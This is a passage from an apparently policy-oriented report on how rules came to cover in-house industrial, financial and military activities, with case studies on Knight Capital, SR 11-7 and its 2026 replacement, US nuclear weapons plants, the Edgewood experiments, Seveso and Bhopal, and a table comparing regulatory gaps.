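Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, had built its own router, a program that split each order to buy or sell shares into smaller orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old function in the router called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the part of the program that counted how many shares the router had already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders after the original one had been filled.

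In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's new code reused a flag (a setting inside each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server read the flag in the old way and started Power Peg. Knight's staff could not find the cause, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers began to send unwanted orders too. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of these stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so other investors traded at distorted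 prices.

Knight could have caught the problem earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. But Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to its order entry, so the router kept trading when the firm passed its limits, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

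The market access rule therefore addressed the right problem. A control that blocked orders above a fixed limit would have stopped most of the loss, and Knight could have installed one without understanding Power Peg. That gives the rule an advantage over SR 11-7, which depends on reviewers finding the fault in a model. But the SEC did not check Knight's controls before the firm used its router. It relied on Knight to review them every year and on the chief executive to certify that they complied with the rule. The SEC later found both the reviews and the 2012 certification inadequate.

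Knight survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days, and a rival took it over the following year. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, in what the SEC (2013) described as the first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably added little to the firm's reasons for being careful. The case may have mattered more to other brokers, who learned from the order what the SEC expected.

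### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, tried to go further in November 2015 by proposing Regulation AT, short for automated trading. The rule would have required firms that traded futures by algorithm to test their programs, install controls on their orders and report on them. Many firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC if they had direct electronic access to an exchange.

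The most disputed part of the proposal concerned source code, the human-readable text of a program. Each firm would have had to keep its code and a history of changes to it, and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect both on request. The CFTC could already demand code by subpoena, a formal order that a firm can challenge in court, but the proposal would have let it inspect code without one.

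Timothy Massad, then the agency's chairman, argued that regulators needed to be able to reconstruct what an algorithm had done when a market was disrupted. Trading firms replied that their code was their most valuable secret and that a government agency might not keep it safe. Their worry was reasonable, since hackers had recently stolen the personnel records of millions of federal employees. Christopher Giancarlo, a Republican commissioner, objected that the proposal would take away owners' right to contest a demand for their property.

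The CFTC revised the plan in November 2016 to limit the rule to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, and to require its staff to get a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners before seeing source code. The changes did not satisfy the critics, and Giancarlo became acting chairman two months later. The CFTC formally withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020. That December it adopted a short set of principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, but give the CFTC no new power over source code.

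Routine access to code probably would not have prevented either of the 2012 losses. Knight's new code worked but was missing from one server, so reading it would not have revealed the fault. A regulator might have noticed that Power Peg was still there and that Knight had reused its flag, but only if they knew what to look for. Access would have been more useful afterwards, for working out what had happened, but the SEC did that at Knight without Regulation AT.

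### The 2026 replacement for SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the bank regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and replaced it with looser guidance. They also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods, and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need can use the model before validation if it takes extra care. The guidance describes keeping an inventory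 of models as common industry practice, and lets the frequency of validation vary with the model.

JPMorgan's VaR model would still count, since it used statistical theory. The larger change is that regulators will no longer criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner who had found JPMorgan's staff pasting data between spreadsheets in January 2012 could have objected that the bank was not following SR 11-7. Under the new guidance, the examiner would have to argue that the practice was unsafe, even though it had not yet cost the bank any money.

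The new guidance applies to older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. SR 11-7 might not have covered all of these systems either, because it applied only to methods with quantitative output, and a system that drafts a memo or writes software does not produce a quantitative estimate. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* reports that the regulators plan to ask for public comments on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

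## Who oversaw weapons research that civilian rules exempted?

For more than forty years, the plants that made American nuclear weapons had almost no outside oversight, whereas JPMorgan's risk models had an outside supervisor, though it was slow to act. The federal agency that ran the plants also wrote their safety rules and judged whether they complied. The Army had similar freedom when it tested drugs and nerve agents on its own soldiers. Courts and Congress later gave outsiders some authority over the weapons plants, but the Department of Energy still regulates most of its own nuclear safety.

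### One agency as operator and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a monopoly over the material for nuclear weapons and the plants that made it. Contractors such as General Electric ran the sites under the AEC's direction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but they needed an AEC licence to possess or operate one, whether or not they sold anything. The licence requirement therefore covered in-house use, but the Act exempted the AEC's own weapons sites and the contractors who ran them.

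By the early 1970s, critics were objecting that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave the licensing of commercial reactors to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The weapons plants went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. That agency, and later the department, both ran the plants and regulated them, so the conflict of interest remained in the weapons programme.

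According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002), the department and its predecessors had held authority to regulate their own nuclear and worker safety since 1946, and no independent regulator licensed or inspected their facilities. The sites did have safety staff, and a congressional committee had access to their secrets.

### The Green Run

At Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington state, self-regulation worked fairly well at first. Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air between 1944 and 1947, according to the *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.) When the AEC took over in 1947, its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Hanford began letting its used fuel cool longer before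 dissolving it, and installed scrubbers to clean the exhaust. By 1949 its daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

The Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting the gases they gave off. Its test flights could not detect Hanford's emissions from more than two miles away, because the plant's emissions had fallen too low. In October 1949 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to a larger, deliberate release. Early on 3 December, Hanford's staff dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the scrubbers off. The stack released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, almost certainly more than on any other day in the plant's history. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) put the total for all radioactive materials at almost 28,000 curies.

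The weather was worse than the planners had hoped, and the plume hung over the area for days. Radioactivity on vegetation reached 400 times the long-term level that scientists then thought could injure livestock. Nobody warned the people living nearby, and the government kept the release secret until 1986. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged the effects on public health quite limited, but thought this was partly luck. The planners did not know that people, especially children, would take in most of the iodine through milk. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repeat.

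The release, which became known as the Green Run, was only about 1% of the iodine Hanford emitted in its worst years. It matters here because the organisations that had introduced the safeguards could suspend them for a night without asking anyone else.

### Mercury, plutonium and the clean-up bill

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. In May 1983, a few months after a federal employee complained of pollution at Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy disclosed that Y-12 had lost about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Some of it had run into a creek that flows through the city, some had soaked into the ground, and the department could not account for much of the rest.

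At Rocky Flats, near Denver, contractors made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. After a serious fire in 1969, independent scientists tested the soil outside the fence and found plutonium, most of which had come from leaking drums of waste. In 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty to ten of them in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

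Outside regulation would not have prevented all of this. Most of Y-12's mercury losses happened in the 1950s and early 1960s, before the EPA existed, when private factories also polluted rivers with little restraint. The exemption probably mattered more after Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972 and a hazardous waste law in 1976. Private factories then needed permits for their waste, while the Department of Energy argued that its weapons plants did not.

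The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) estimates the department's remaining liability for clean-up and disposal at $539 billion, mostly for the weapons complex. The auditors accepted the department's accounts except for parts of this estimate at four sites or offices, including Hanford. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the work could last until 2122. These figures show how much of the programme's cost its managers left for later, but they are a poor measure of what self-regulation cost, because even a carefully supervised plutonium factory leaves waste that is expensive to bury.

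### LEAF v. Hodel

The 1976 waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, applies to federal facilities except where it would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy read that exception as exempting Y-12 entirely. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued, and Tennessee joined them.

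The Department of Energy argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred states from regulating its activities and left waste standards to the department. It also argued that the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal hazardous waste law, would force it to disclose nuclear secrets. In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984), Judge Robert Taylor rejected all three arguments. He found that the department's Y-12 weapons plant was already subject to state and local rules under other environmental laws, and that the department's power to set safety standards was not exclusive. The department had supported its secrecy claim with only a "conclusory statement". If the waste law did conflict with secrecy, the department could have asked the president to exempt Y-12, but it had apparently never done so.

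Taylor also found that Y-12 was breaking the Clean Water Act. Its permit covered four discharge points, but more than 200 other pipes emptied into a single creek. The department had claimed that a permit for some discharges covered the rest unless someone appealed.

Taylor ordered the department to apply for the missing permits "with all deliberate speed", but imposed no fine and did not stop any work, because Y-12 was essential to national defence and the department had begun to reduce the harm. The department itself remained responsible for radioactive waste.

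The weapons plants produced large amounts of waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. A 1987 federal rule gave the EPA and the states control of the chemical part and left the radioactive part under the Atomic Energy Act, as Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities Now Subject to RCRA* explained at the time. The Department of Energy still resisted at Rocky Flats, where a court held in Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991) that it had illegally stored such waste without a permit.

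In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of the waste and water laws. Congress reversed the ruling for the waste law that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine the Department of Energy as they would a private company. The Act also required the department to list its mixed waste and submit plans for treating it. Weapons plants now faced roughly the same penalties as other factories, sixteen years after the waste law passed.

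### A safety board that can only recommend

None of this covered the danger of a nuclear accident. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, with five expert members and its own technical staff, to review safety at the weapons sites. According to the board, Congress acted because serious health and safety problems had built up at ageing plants during nearly half a century without independent oversight.

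The Board can investigate, inspect and recommend. The Secretary of Energy must answer each formal recommendation publicly and produce a plan for any the department accepts. But the Secretary may reject a recommendation, and the Board cannot fine anyone or close a building. The U.S. Code's *Mission and functions of Board* describes the Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the sites. The Board's reviews of new facilities are not allowed to delay construction.

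The Board has achieved more than its lack of formal power might suggest. In 1994, for instance, it warned that plutonium left in tanks and containers when production stopped was becoming dangerous. The department accepted the recommendation and spent years making the material safe.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) reports that the department's leaders committed in 1993 to outside regulation of worker safety and later planned to phase out self-regulation over ten years. In late 1997 the department chose to run a pilot project instead. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) reports that the NRC and the federal workplace safety agency simulated regulation at a few sites, and that the department and the NRC then disagreed about what real regulation would cost and whether it was worth it. By 2002 the department described its position on outside regulation as "neutral", and Congress has never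 made the change.

### What self-regulation remains

States now enforce waste permits at many of the sites, while the department regulates nuclear safety and radioactive waste. The department can fine its contractors, but it also depends on them to produce weapons on schedule. The Board is the main independent check on the areas the department regulates, and has become much weaker since 2025.

The Board lost its quorum in January 2025 and was down to one member by October (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). After a year without a quorum, it can no longer issue formal recommendations, only "nonbinding advice", according to The Spokesman-Review. The department therefore no longer has to give the public answers that had been the Board's main source of influence.

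The department has also withheld information from the Board, although the law has required "prompt and unfettered access" since 2019. The Board's remaining member, Patricia Lee (2026), told Congress in July that the department had explicitly denied eight of the Board's requests in the latest reporting period. One blocked review concerned the electrical testers that are supposed to protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the department refused to share schedules of highly hazardous work at the Nevada site.

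In August 2026 the department revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four under an initiative called Project Velocity. It says the changes will streamline oversight and strengthen national security work (Edwards, 2026, *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*). In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to investigate because they were worried that the changes weaken safety protections and end standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. It is too early to know whether they are right. Because the department writes its own rules, it could make all fifty changes in a day, and the Board says it did not get to see many of the drafts.

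### The Edgewood experiments

From 1955 to 1975, the army tested more than 250 chemicals on about 6,700 soldiers at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. The chemicals included nerve agents, LSD and BZ, a drug that causes days of delirium. The army wanted to know how these chemicals would affect troops and which treatments worked.

In 1953 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, required informed, written consent from every human subject in weapons research, but his memorandum was top secret, so subjects could not know what it entitled them to. The soldiers at Edgewood were volunteers, but the army often did not tell them what substances they would be given.

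Drug law covers trials on volunteers as well as sales, so it might have provided an outside check. From 1963, researchers had to submit safety data to the FDA before starting a trial. The gap arose because the FDA agreed to let the Defense Department put classified drug studies through its own review instead.

James Stanley, an army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 for what he thought was a test of protective clothing. The army secretly gave him LSD. He later suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and his marriage broke up. He learned the likely reason in 1975, when the army wrote asking him to join a follow-up study of people who had received the drug.

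Stanley sued, but in *United States v. Stanley* (1987) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that service members cannot claim damages for violations of their constitutional rights when the injury arises from military service. The majority feared that such lawsuits would draw judges into military discipline. Y-12's neighbours had been able to sue the Department of Energy over its waste, but Stanley had to rely on Congress, which passed a special law that eventually brought him about $400,000.

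The extent of lasting harm from the experiments is uncertain. The National Research Council followed up the volunteers in the 1980s and found no clear pattern of long-term illness, though its studies could have missed rare or subtle effects. Regardless of the harm, it was wrong to experiment on the volunteers without proper consent. The army stopped the tests in 1975 amid congressional hearings. Since 1997, a statute has banned the Defense Department from testing chemical or biological agents on people. It allows exceptions for purposes such as medical research and protection, but only with informed consent.

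### Did secrecy, urgency and expertise justify the exemptions?

Lawmakers still exempt military work from civilian rules, as the EU did in its AI Act, and they have some good reasons, most obviously the need for secrecy. In the 1950s, figures on radioactive contamination in the Columbia River could have helped the Soviet Union work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. But officials also feared bad publicity, and for both reasons Hanford published no figures or warnings about contaminated fish until many years later.

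The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments distinguished between hiding a risk and hiding its purpose or the technology behind it. The government kept the designs of its atomic bombs secret, for example, but often told the public when it was about to test one. The committee could not say whether a warning before the Green Run would have been safe. But it found that decades of silence had left many people near Hanford unwilling to believe official studies of their health, even reassuring ones.

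Outside reviewers have since shown that they can report on hazards without giving away weapon designs. In summer 2026 the Board told Congress about a fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, at Los Alamos in New Mexico. It was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the required automatic fire suppression, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). That information is useful to people living near the plant and would be of little help to a foreign weapons designer. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments was not sure that modern environmental law would prevent another Green Run, because secrecy can undermine the procedures for review and public comment.

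Urgency was a strong argument during the Second World War but a weaker one afterwards. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work do not mention the Green Run, so the results may not have been worth much. Taylor's 1984 order also shows a court can require permits without halting production. But outside enforcement can be very disruptive. Rocky Flats stopped making plutonium cores in 1989, the year of the raid, and for decades afterwards the United States had no plant that could make them in quantity. Earlier inspections might have fixed the plant's problems before they became so serious, but would also have slowed production.

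The best evidence for leaving oversight to the experts comes from the navy. Its reactor programme has no outside licence and, by its own account, has operated since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Its director serves a long fixed term and is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, which probably gives the programme more reason to deal with problems early. The argument is much weaker for the mercury and solvents at Y-12, since regulators already dealt with such waste at ordinary factories. By the mid-1990s the EPA and Tennessee were issuing permits for the Oak Ridge sites and inspecting them, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Compliance*, and Y-12 went on making parts for nuclear weapons.

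## What kinds of rule have reached in-house use, and what brought them about?

Two kinds of rule have reached in-house use fairly reliably. One imposes duties on sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. The other requires a company to get permission before it starts certain tests, such as drug trials, or runs certain machines, such as nuclear reactors. Lawmakers often wrote these rules after a disaster, but some came without one, and some disasters led to no lasting change.

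### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976 a reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, north of Milan. The plant made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of herbicides and bactericides. A cloud containing TCDD, an extremely toxic dioxin, escaped and drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) reports that thousands of people were exposed, and that faster production and poor management of procedures contributed to the accident. The dioxin was an unwanted impurity that formed when the mixture overheated, so a law on products for sale would have covered the trichlorophenol but not the dioxin.

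The dangerous substance at Bhopal, in central India, was methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very toxic liquid that Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary used as an intermediate in making a pesticide called Sevin. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the plant at first had approval only to mix pesticides from ingredients such as imported methyl isocyanate, in fairly small quantities. Competition later led the company to make the ingredients itself, on a site zoned for light industry. It stored the methyl isocyanate in bulk, although large German and Japanese companies refused to keep it in large tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*.

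On the night of 2 December 1984, at the Bhopal plant, about a ton of water got into a tank holding some 40 tons of methyl isocyanate and set off a reaction that heated the tank. Staff had drained the coolant from the tank's refrigeration unit to use elsewhere in the plant. Three weeks before the leak, they had switched off the scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas. The flare meant to burn off the gas had not worked for three months. The gas escaped over about 90 minutes and may have reached more than 200,000 people, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*.

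The official death toll from the Bhopal gas leak has roughly doubled since the 1980s. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) gives the government's figures as 2,660 deaths in 1988, 5,295 in 2010 and 5,479 in October 2022. Union Carbide paid $470 million under a 1989 settlement based on assumed totals of about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries. By 2022 the government had counted 527,727 minor injuries. Broughton cites much higher unofficial estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

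A better law alone might not have prevented the disaster. Broughton reports that the local government knew about safety problems at the plant but was reluctant to burden a large employer that was already struggling.

### Rules based on quantity

The European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), usually called the Seveso Directive, applied to anyone in charge of a hazardous industrial activity, whether or not they sold anything. If a site had more than a listed quantity of a dangerous substance, its operator had to tell the authorities what the substance was, how an accident could happen and what the emergency plans were. Stored chemicals, products, by-products and residues all counted towards the quantity. The authorities had to prepare an emergency plan for the surrounding area, and people living nearby had to receive safety instructions.

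Operators with smaller quantities still had a general duty to prevent major accidents and had to be able to prove at any time that they had identified the hazards. Operators of new plants had to send their notification a reasonable time before opening. Those with existing plants had until July 1989, 13 years after the Seveso accident, to supply the full information. The directive did not apply to nuclear or military installations, so it would not have covered a European equivalent of the Y-12 weapons plant.

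The threshold for methyl isocyanate was one tonne, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1982). *Council Directive 87/216/EEC* (1987) cut it to 150 kilograms. The tank at Bhopal held about 40 times the original threshold and 270 times the new one.

Suppose a European plant kept 500 kilograms of methyl isocyanate. Under the 1982 threshold, it would have had only the general duty to prevent accidents, but under the 1987 threshold, it would also have had to notify the authorities. The company could avoid notification by cutting its stock to 140 kilograms, for example by using the chemical almost as fast as it made it. This would also make the plant safer, because less gas could escape. Moving some of the stock to a building across the road would not avoid notification, because the directive combined the quantities at a manufacturer's installations less than 500 metres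 apart.

Bhopal probably influenced the 1987 directive. The Commission published its proposal in November 1985, less than a year after the leak. The directive also cut the threshold for phosgene, a raw material for methyl isocyanate, from 20 tonnes to 750 kilograms. However, the directive does not mention Bhopal, and the Council was already due to review the thresholds by January 1986.

It is less clear that the directive would have required notification of the dioxin at Seveso, TCDD. The threshold for TCDD was one kilogram, and some estimates of the release are below that. The duty to notify also depended on someone recognising in advance that the process could produce that much.

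The current EU rules divide sites into two tiers. All operators must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents, and those with larger quantities of dangerous substances must also prepare a safety report and an internal emergency plan, according to IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022). The rules cover about 11,000 sites.

The United States began by requiring disclosure. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires businesses to tell emergency planners and fire services which hazardous chemicals they hold and how much of each. EPA's *What is EPCRA?* says that the Bhopal leak prompted the concerns behind the Act, and EPA's *More on EPCRA* adds that a similar leak occurred in West Virginia about six months later. The Act also requires many factories to report their yearly releases of listed chemicals. GenX, the chemical that Fayetteville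 Works discharged into the Cape Fear River, was not added to the list until 2020.

Disclosure alone does not make a plant safer, and in 1990 Congress ordered two sets of rules to prevent accidents. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, issued its rule in 1992. The rule applies to any process that involves a listed chemical at or above its threshold quantity, according to the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The EPA published its list of chemicals in 1994 and its main rule, which protects the public outside the plant, in 1996.

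According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the operator must work out the worst release that could happen, review its past accidents, run a prevention programme, coordinate with local emergency services and send the EPA a plan. The duties are lighter for a process that has had no recent accident with off-site effects and whose worst-case release could not reach places such as schools or hospitals.

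### Do the quantity rules prevent accidents?

The EPA counted 147 accidents at 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 facilities in 2023. The rate fell by roughly 40%, from about 11.9 to 7.0 accidents per thousand facilities. The agency cites this decline as a reason to withdraw or weaken requirements it added in 2024, such as a duty on some plants to adopt safer technology. It estimates that the changes would save at least $235 million a year. They were still a proposal in August 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

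The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), from a group of former EPA staff, objects that the figures predate the main 2024 requirements and points out that 335 accidents between 2014 and 2023 had effects outside the plant. The decline is encouraging for the older rules, but it doesn't show that they caused it, because they had already applied for 15 years by 2014 and the EPA's comparison includes no similar plants that the rules didn't cover. The decline is also little evidence about the 2024 additions, since plants don't have to follow most of them until 2027.

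The EPA has tried comparing accident rates between states. New Jersey already required plants to consider safer technology, and in 2019 the agency concluded that accident rates under such programmes were no lower than the national rate. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, at most two a year, to support any conclusion. That seems right. Rules against rare disasters are generally hard to evaluate, because they can work for decades while accidents remain too few to show that they do.

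The European evidence is no stronger. The European Commission credits the Seveso rules with a significant reduction in risk. An official review, summarised by the legislation tracker Parltrack, found that the second Seveso directive had contributed to a low frequency of major accidents. Neither statement comes with an estimate of what would have happened without the rules. Serious accidents have continued, including a fire in Rouen, France, in 2019 and an explosion in Leverkusen, Germany, in 2021.

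### Permission before use

Some US laws require a company to satisfy a regulator before it has anything to sell. A pesticide needs EPA registration before anyone distributes or sells it, and a company generally needs an experimental use permit to test an unregistered one in the field. Stix and colleagues explain that the applicant must give the EPA the results of appropriate earlier tests, including how the pesticide affects its target, other plants and animals, and the environment. The EPA can refuse the permit if the safety data are insufficient. The EPA generally presumes that no permit is needed for laboratory tests or for field trials on ten acres or less, so Stix and colleagues are too broad in describing the permit as a condition of all testing before sale.

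Congress brought drug trials under similar control in 1962, after the thalidomide case made a gap in the law obvious. Since 1938, a company had been required to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before marketing a drug, but it could send the drug to doctors for experimental use with little oversight. Around 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell gave thalidomide, a sedative, to more than a thousand American doctors while the FDA was still considering whether to allow its sale, and about 20,000 patients received it. In Europe, where thalidomide was already on the market, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

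Today a company or researcher must send the FDA an investigational new drug application before starting a trial. It contains the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how the drug is made, the plan for the trial and the qualifications of the doctors involved. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the participants must normally give informed consent.

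The owner of a research reactor, often a university, also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The owner must submit a safety analysis that covers the design and possible accidents, and show that it has the staff and money to run the reactor safely. It also needs plans for emergencies and security, and the reactor's operators need their own licences. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to impose on research reactors only the "minimum amount of regulation" that safety and security allow.

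None of these laws requires permission for research in general. A company can invent a pesticide or give a new drug to mice without asking the EPA or the FDA. It needs permission to test the pesticide on a large field or the drug on a human volunteer, or when its work requires a reactor, which is hard to hide. Regulators therefore don't have to decide when research has turned into use, a problem that troubled the drafters of the 1977 recombinant DNA bills.

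### The cases compared

The table covers cases in which a rule failed to cover something. Years are counted from the rule that left the gap to when the gap was closed, except for Seveso and Bhopal, where they are counted from the accident.

| Case | Original trigger | What escaped | Harm | Repair | Years | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals, US | Manufacture, 1976 | By-products with no separate commercial use | GenX in a river supplying about 200,000 people | State order against one company, 2019 | 43, for one plant | The by-product exemption |
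| Genetic engineering, US | Federal research funding, 1976 | Privately funded laboratories | None known | Local rules and a voluntary scheme only | No national repair after 50 | Private work on unlisted organisms |
| Dangerous pathogens, US | Transfer, 1996 | Stocks that laboratories already held | Five deaths in 2001, though registration might not have prevented them | Possession rule, 2002 | 6 | Unlisted pathogens |
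| Medical tests, US | Commercial distribution, 1976 | Tests that laboratories made and used themselves | Some misleading results, frequency unknown | FDA rule of 2024, which a court annulled in 2025 | 48, then undone | Outside review of whether a result matters to health |
| Private funds, US | Number of clients, 1940 | Managers of a few very large funds | LTCM's $3.6 billion rescue | Registration by assets, 2010 | 70 | Family offices such as Archegos |
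| Bank models, US | Use, 2011 | Nothing on paper, but banks checked their own models | JPMorgan's $6.2 billion loss | Orders against the bank, 2013 | 2, for one bank | Generative AI, which the 2026 guidance excludes |
| Weapons plants, US | Handling hazardous waste, 1976 | Plants that the Department of Energy considered exempt | Polluted soil and water, much of it from before 1976 | Court ruling, 1984; state fines, 1992 | 8 and 16 | Nuclear safety, which the department still regulates itself |
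| Drug trials, US | Marketing, 1938 | Drugs sent to doctors for experiments | Thalidomide given to about 20,000 Americans | Trial controls, 1962 | 24 | Work before the first human trial |
| Seveso | No common European rule | Dioxin formed during production | Thousands of people exposed | Seveso Directive, 1982 | 6 | Quantities below the thresholds; military sites |
| Bhopal and the US response | No US law specifically on community reporting of stocks | A stored intermediate | 5,479 deaths in India by the official count | US reporting law, 1986; prevention rules, 1992 and 1996 | 2, 8 and 12 | Unlisted chemicals |

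### What came before the repairs

Many of the rule changes, including those on drug trials, pathogens and hazardous sites, followed disasters. Disasters seem to have led to the fastest change where lawmakers already had a bill or rule to build on. Congress was already considering a drug bill when the thalidomide story broke, and after the anthrax letters it could extend an existing rule on pathogen transfers. Europe had no common rule on industrial accidents when the Seveso chemical release happened in 1976, and it took six years to write one.

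But rules can reach in-house use without a disaster. Britain required notice of genetic engineering from 1978, and the European Community adopted its own rules in 1990, without a known accident in either case. Disasters also don't always lead to such rules. Family offices are still exempt after Archegos, and the federal by-product exemption remains in place after GenX.

It also helps if a regulator can count the thing it wants to control. Tonnes of gas, vials of bacteria and dollars under management can all be used to set a fairly clear trigger. Genetic engineering is harder to count because it is an activity, but Britain regulated it by requiring notice of the work itself. Being easy to count is not enough, however. Congress chose to leave out family offices, although their assets are as easy to measure in dollars as a hedge fund's.

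An existing inspectorate can make a regulatory gap easier to close. Britain already had the Health and Safety Executive to receive notices of genetic engineering, whereas NIH had no inspectors who could enforce its Guidelines in private laboratories. But lawmakers can also create an inspectorate. The Seveso Directive required member states to "set up or appoint" a responsible authority. An existing inspectorate can even be an obstacle. The FDA's rule on laboratory tests failed in court partly because another agency already oversaw laboratories.

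Courts have a poor record of fixing regulatory gaps. The 1984 ruling on Y-12 brought the plant's waste under outside control, but fixing the gaps for pathogens, drug trials and hazardous sites did not depend on a court. Courts also struck down the SEC's 2004 rule on hedge fund managers, its 2024 rule on dealers, and the FDA's rule on tests. Those three rules depended on new readings of old statutes, whereas the Y-12 judge only had to apply a law that already covered federal facilities.

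Legislation has lasted better. Congress passed laws to close the gaps for drug trials, pathogens and most hedge fund managers, and those changes are still in force. An agency can still act alone if its powers are clear, as the SEC did with its 2010 rule on market access. These comparisons rest on about ten cases, most of them American, and several of the possible causes usually appeared together. They can show that neither a disaster nor a court ruling was essential, but not how much each cause contributed.

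### The missing cases

The table probably makes in-house use look more dangerous than it usually is. Much of the evidence about these gaps comes from lawsuits, official inquiries and newspaper investigations, which usually begin after something has gone wrong. If a company used an unregulated chemical safely for thirty years and then stopped, there may be no public record that a gap existed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, once listed six installations in the EU with methyl isocyanate. Few people have heard of them, whereas much has been written about Bhopal. Without a count of the uneventful cases, nobody can calculate how often an in-house gap leads to serious harm.

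The same problem can also hide harm. The Nafion process at Fayetteville Works released GenX for more than thirty years before outside scientists found it in the river. If they had tested for something else, the by-product exemption might still look harmless. The clean record of private genetic engineering laboratories is more reassuring, because an epidemic would be hard to miss. But a small infection among staff might never have become public.

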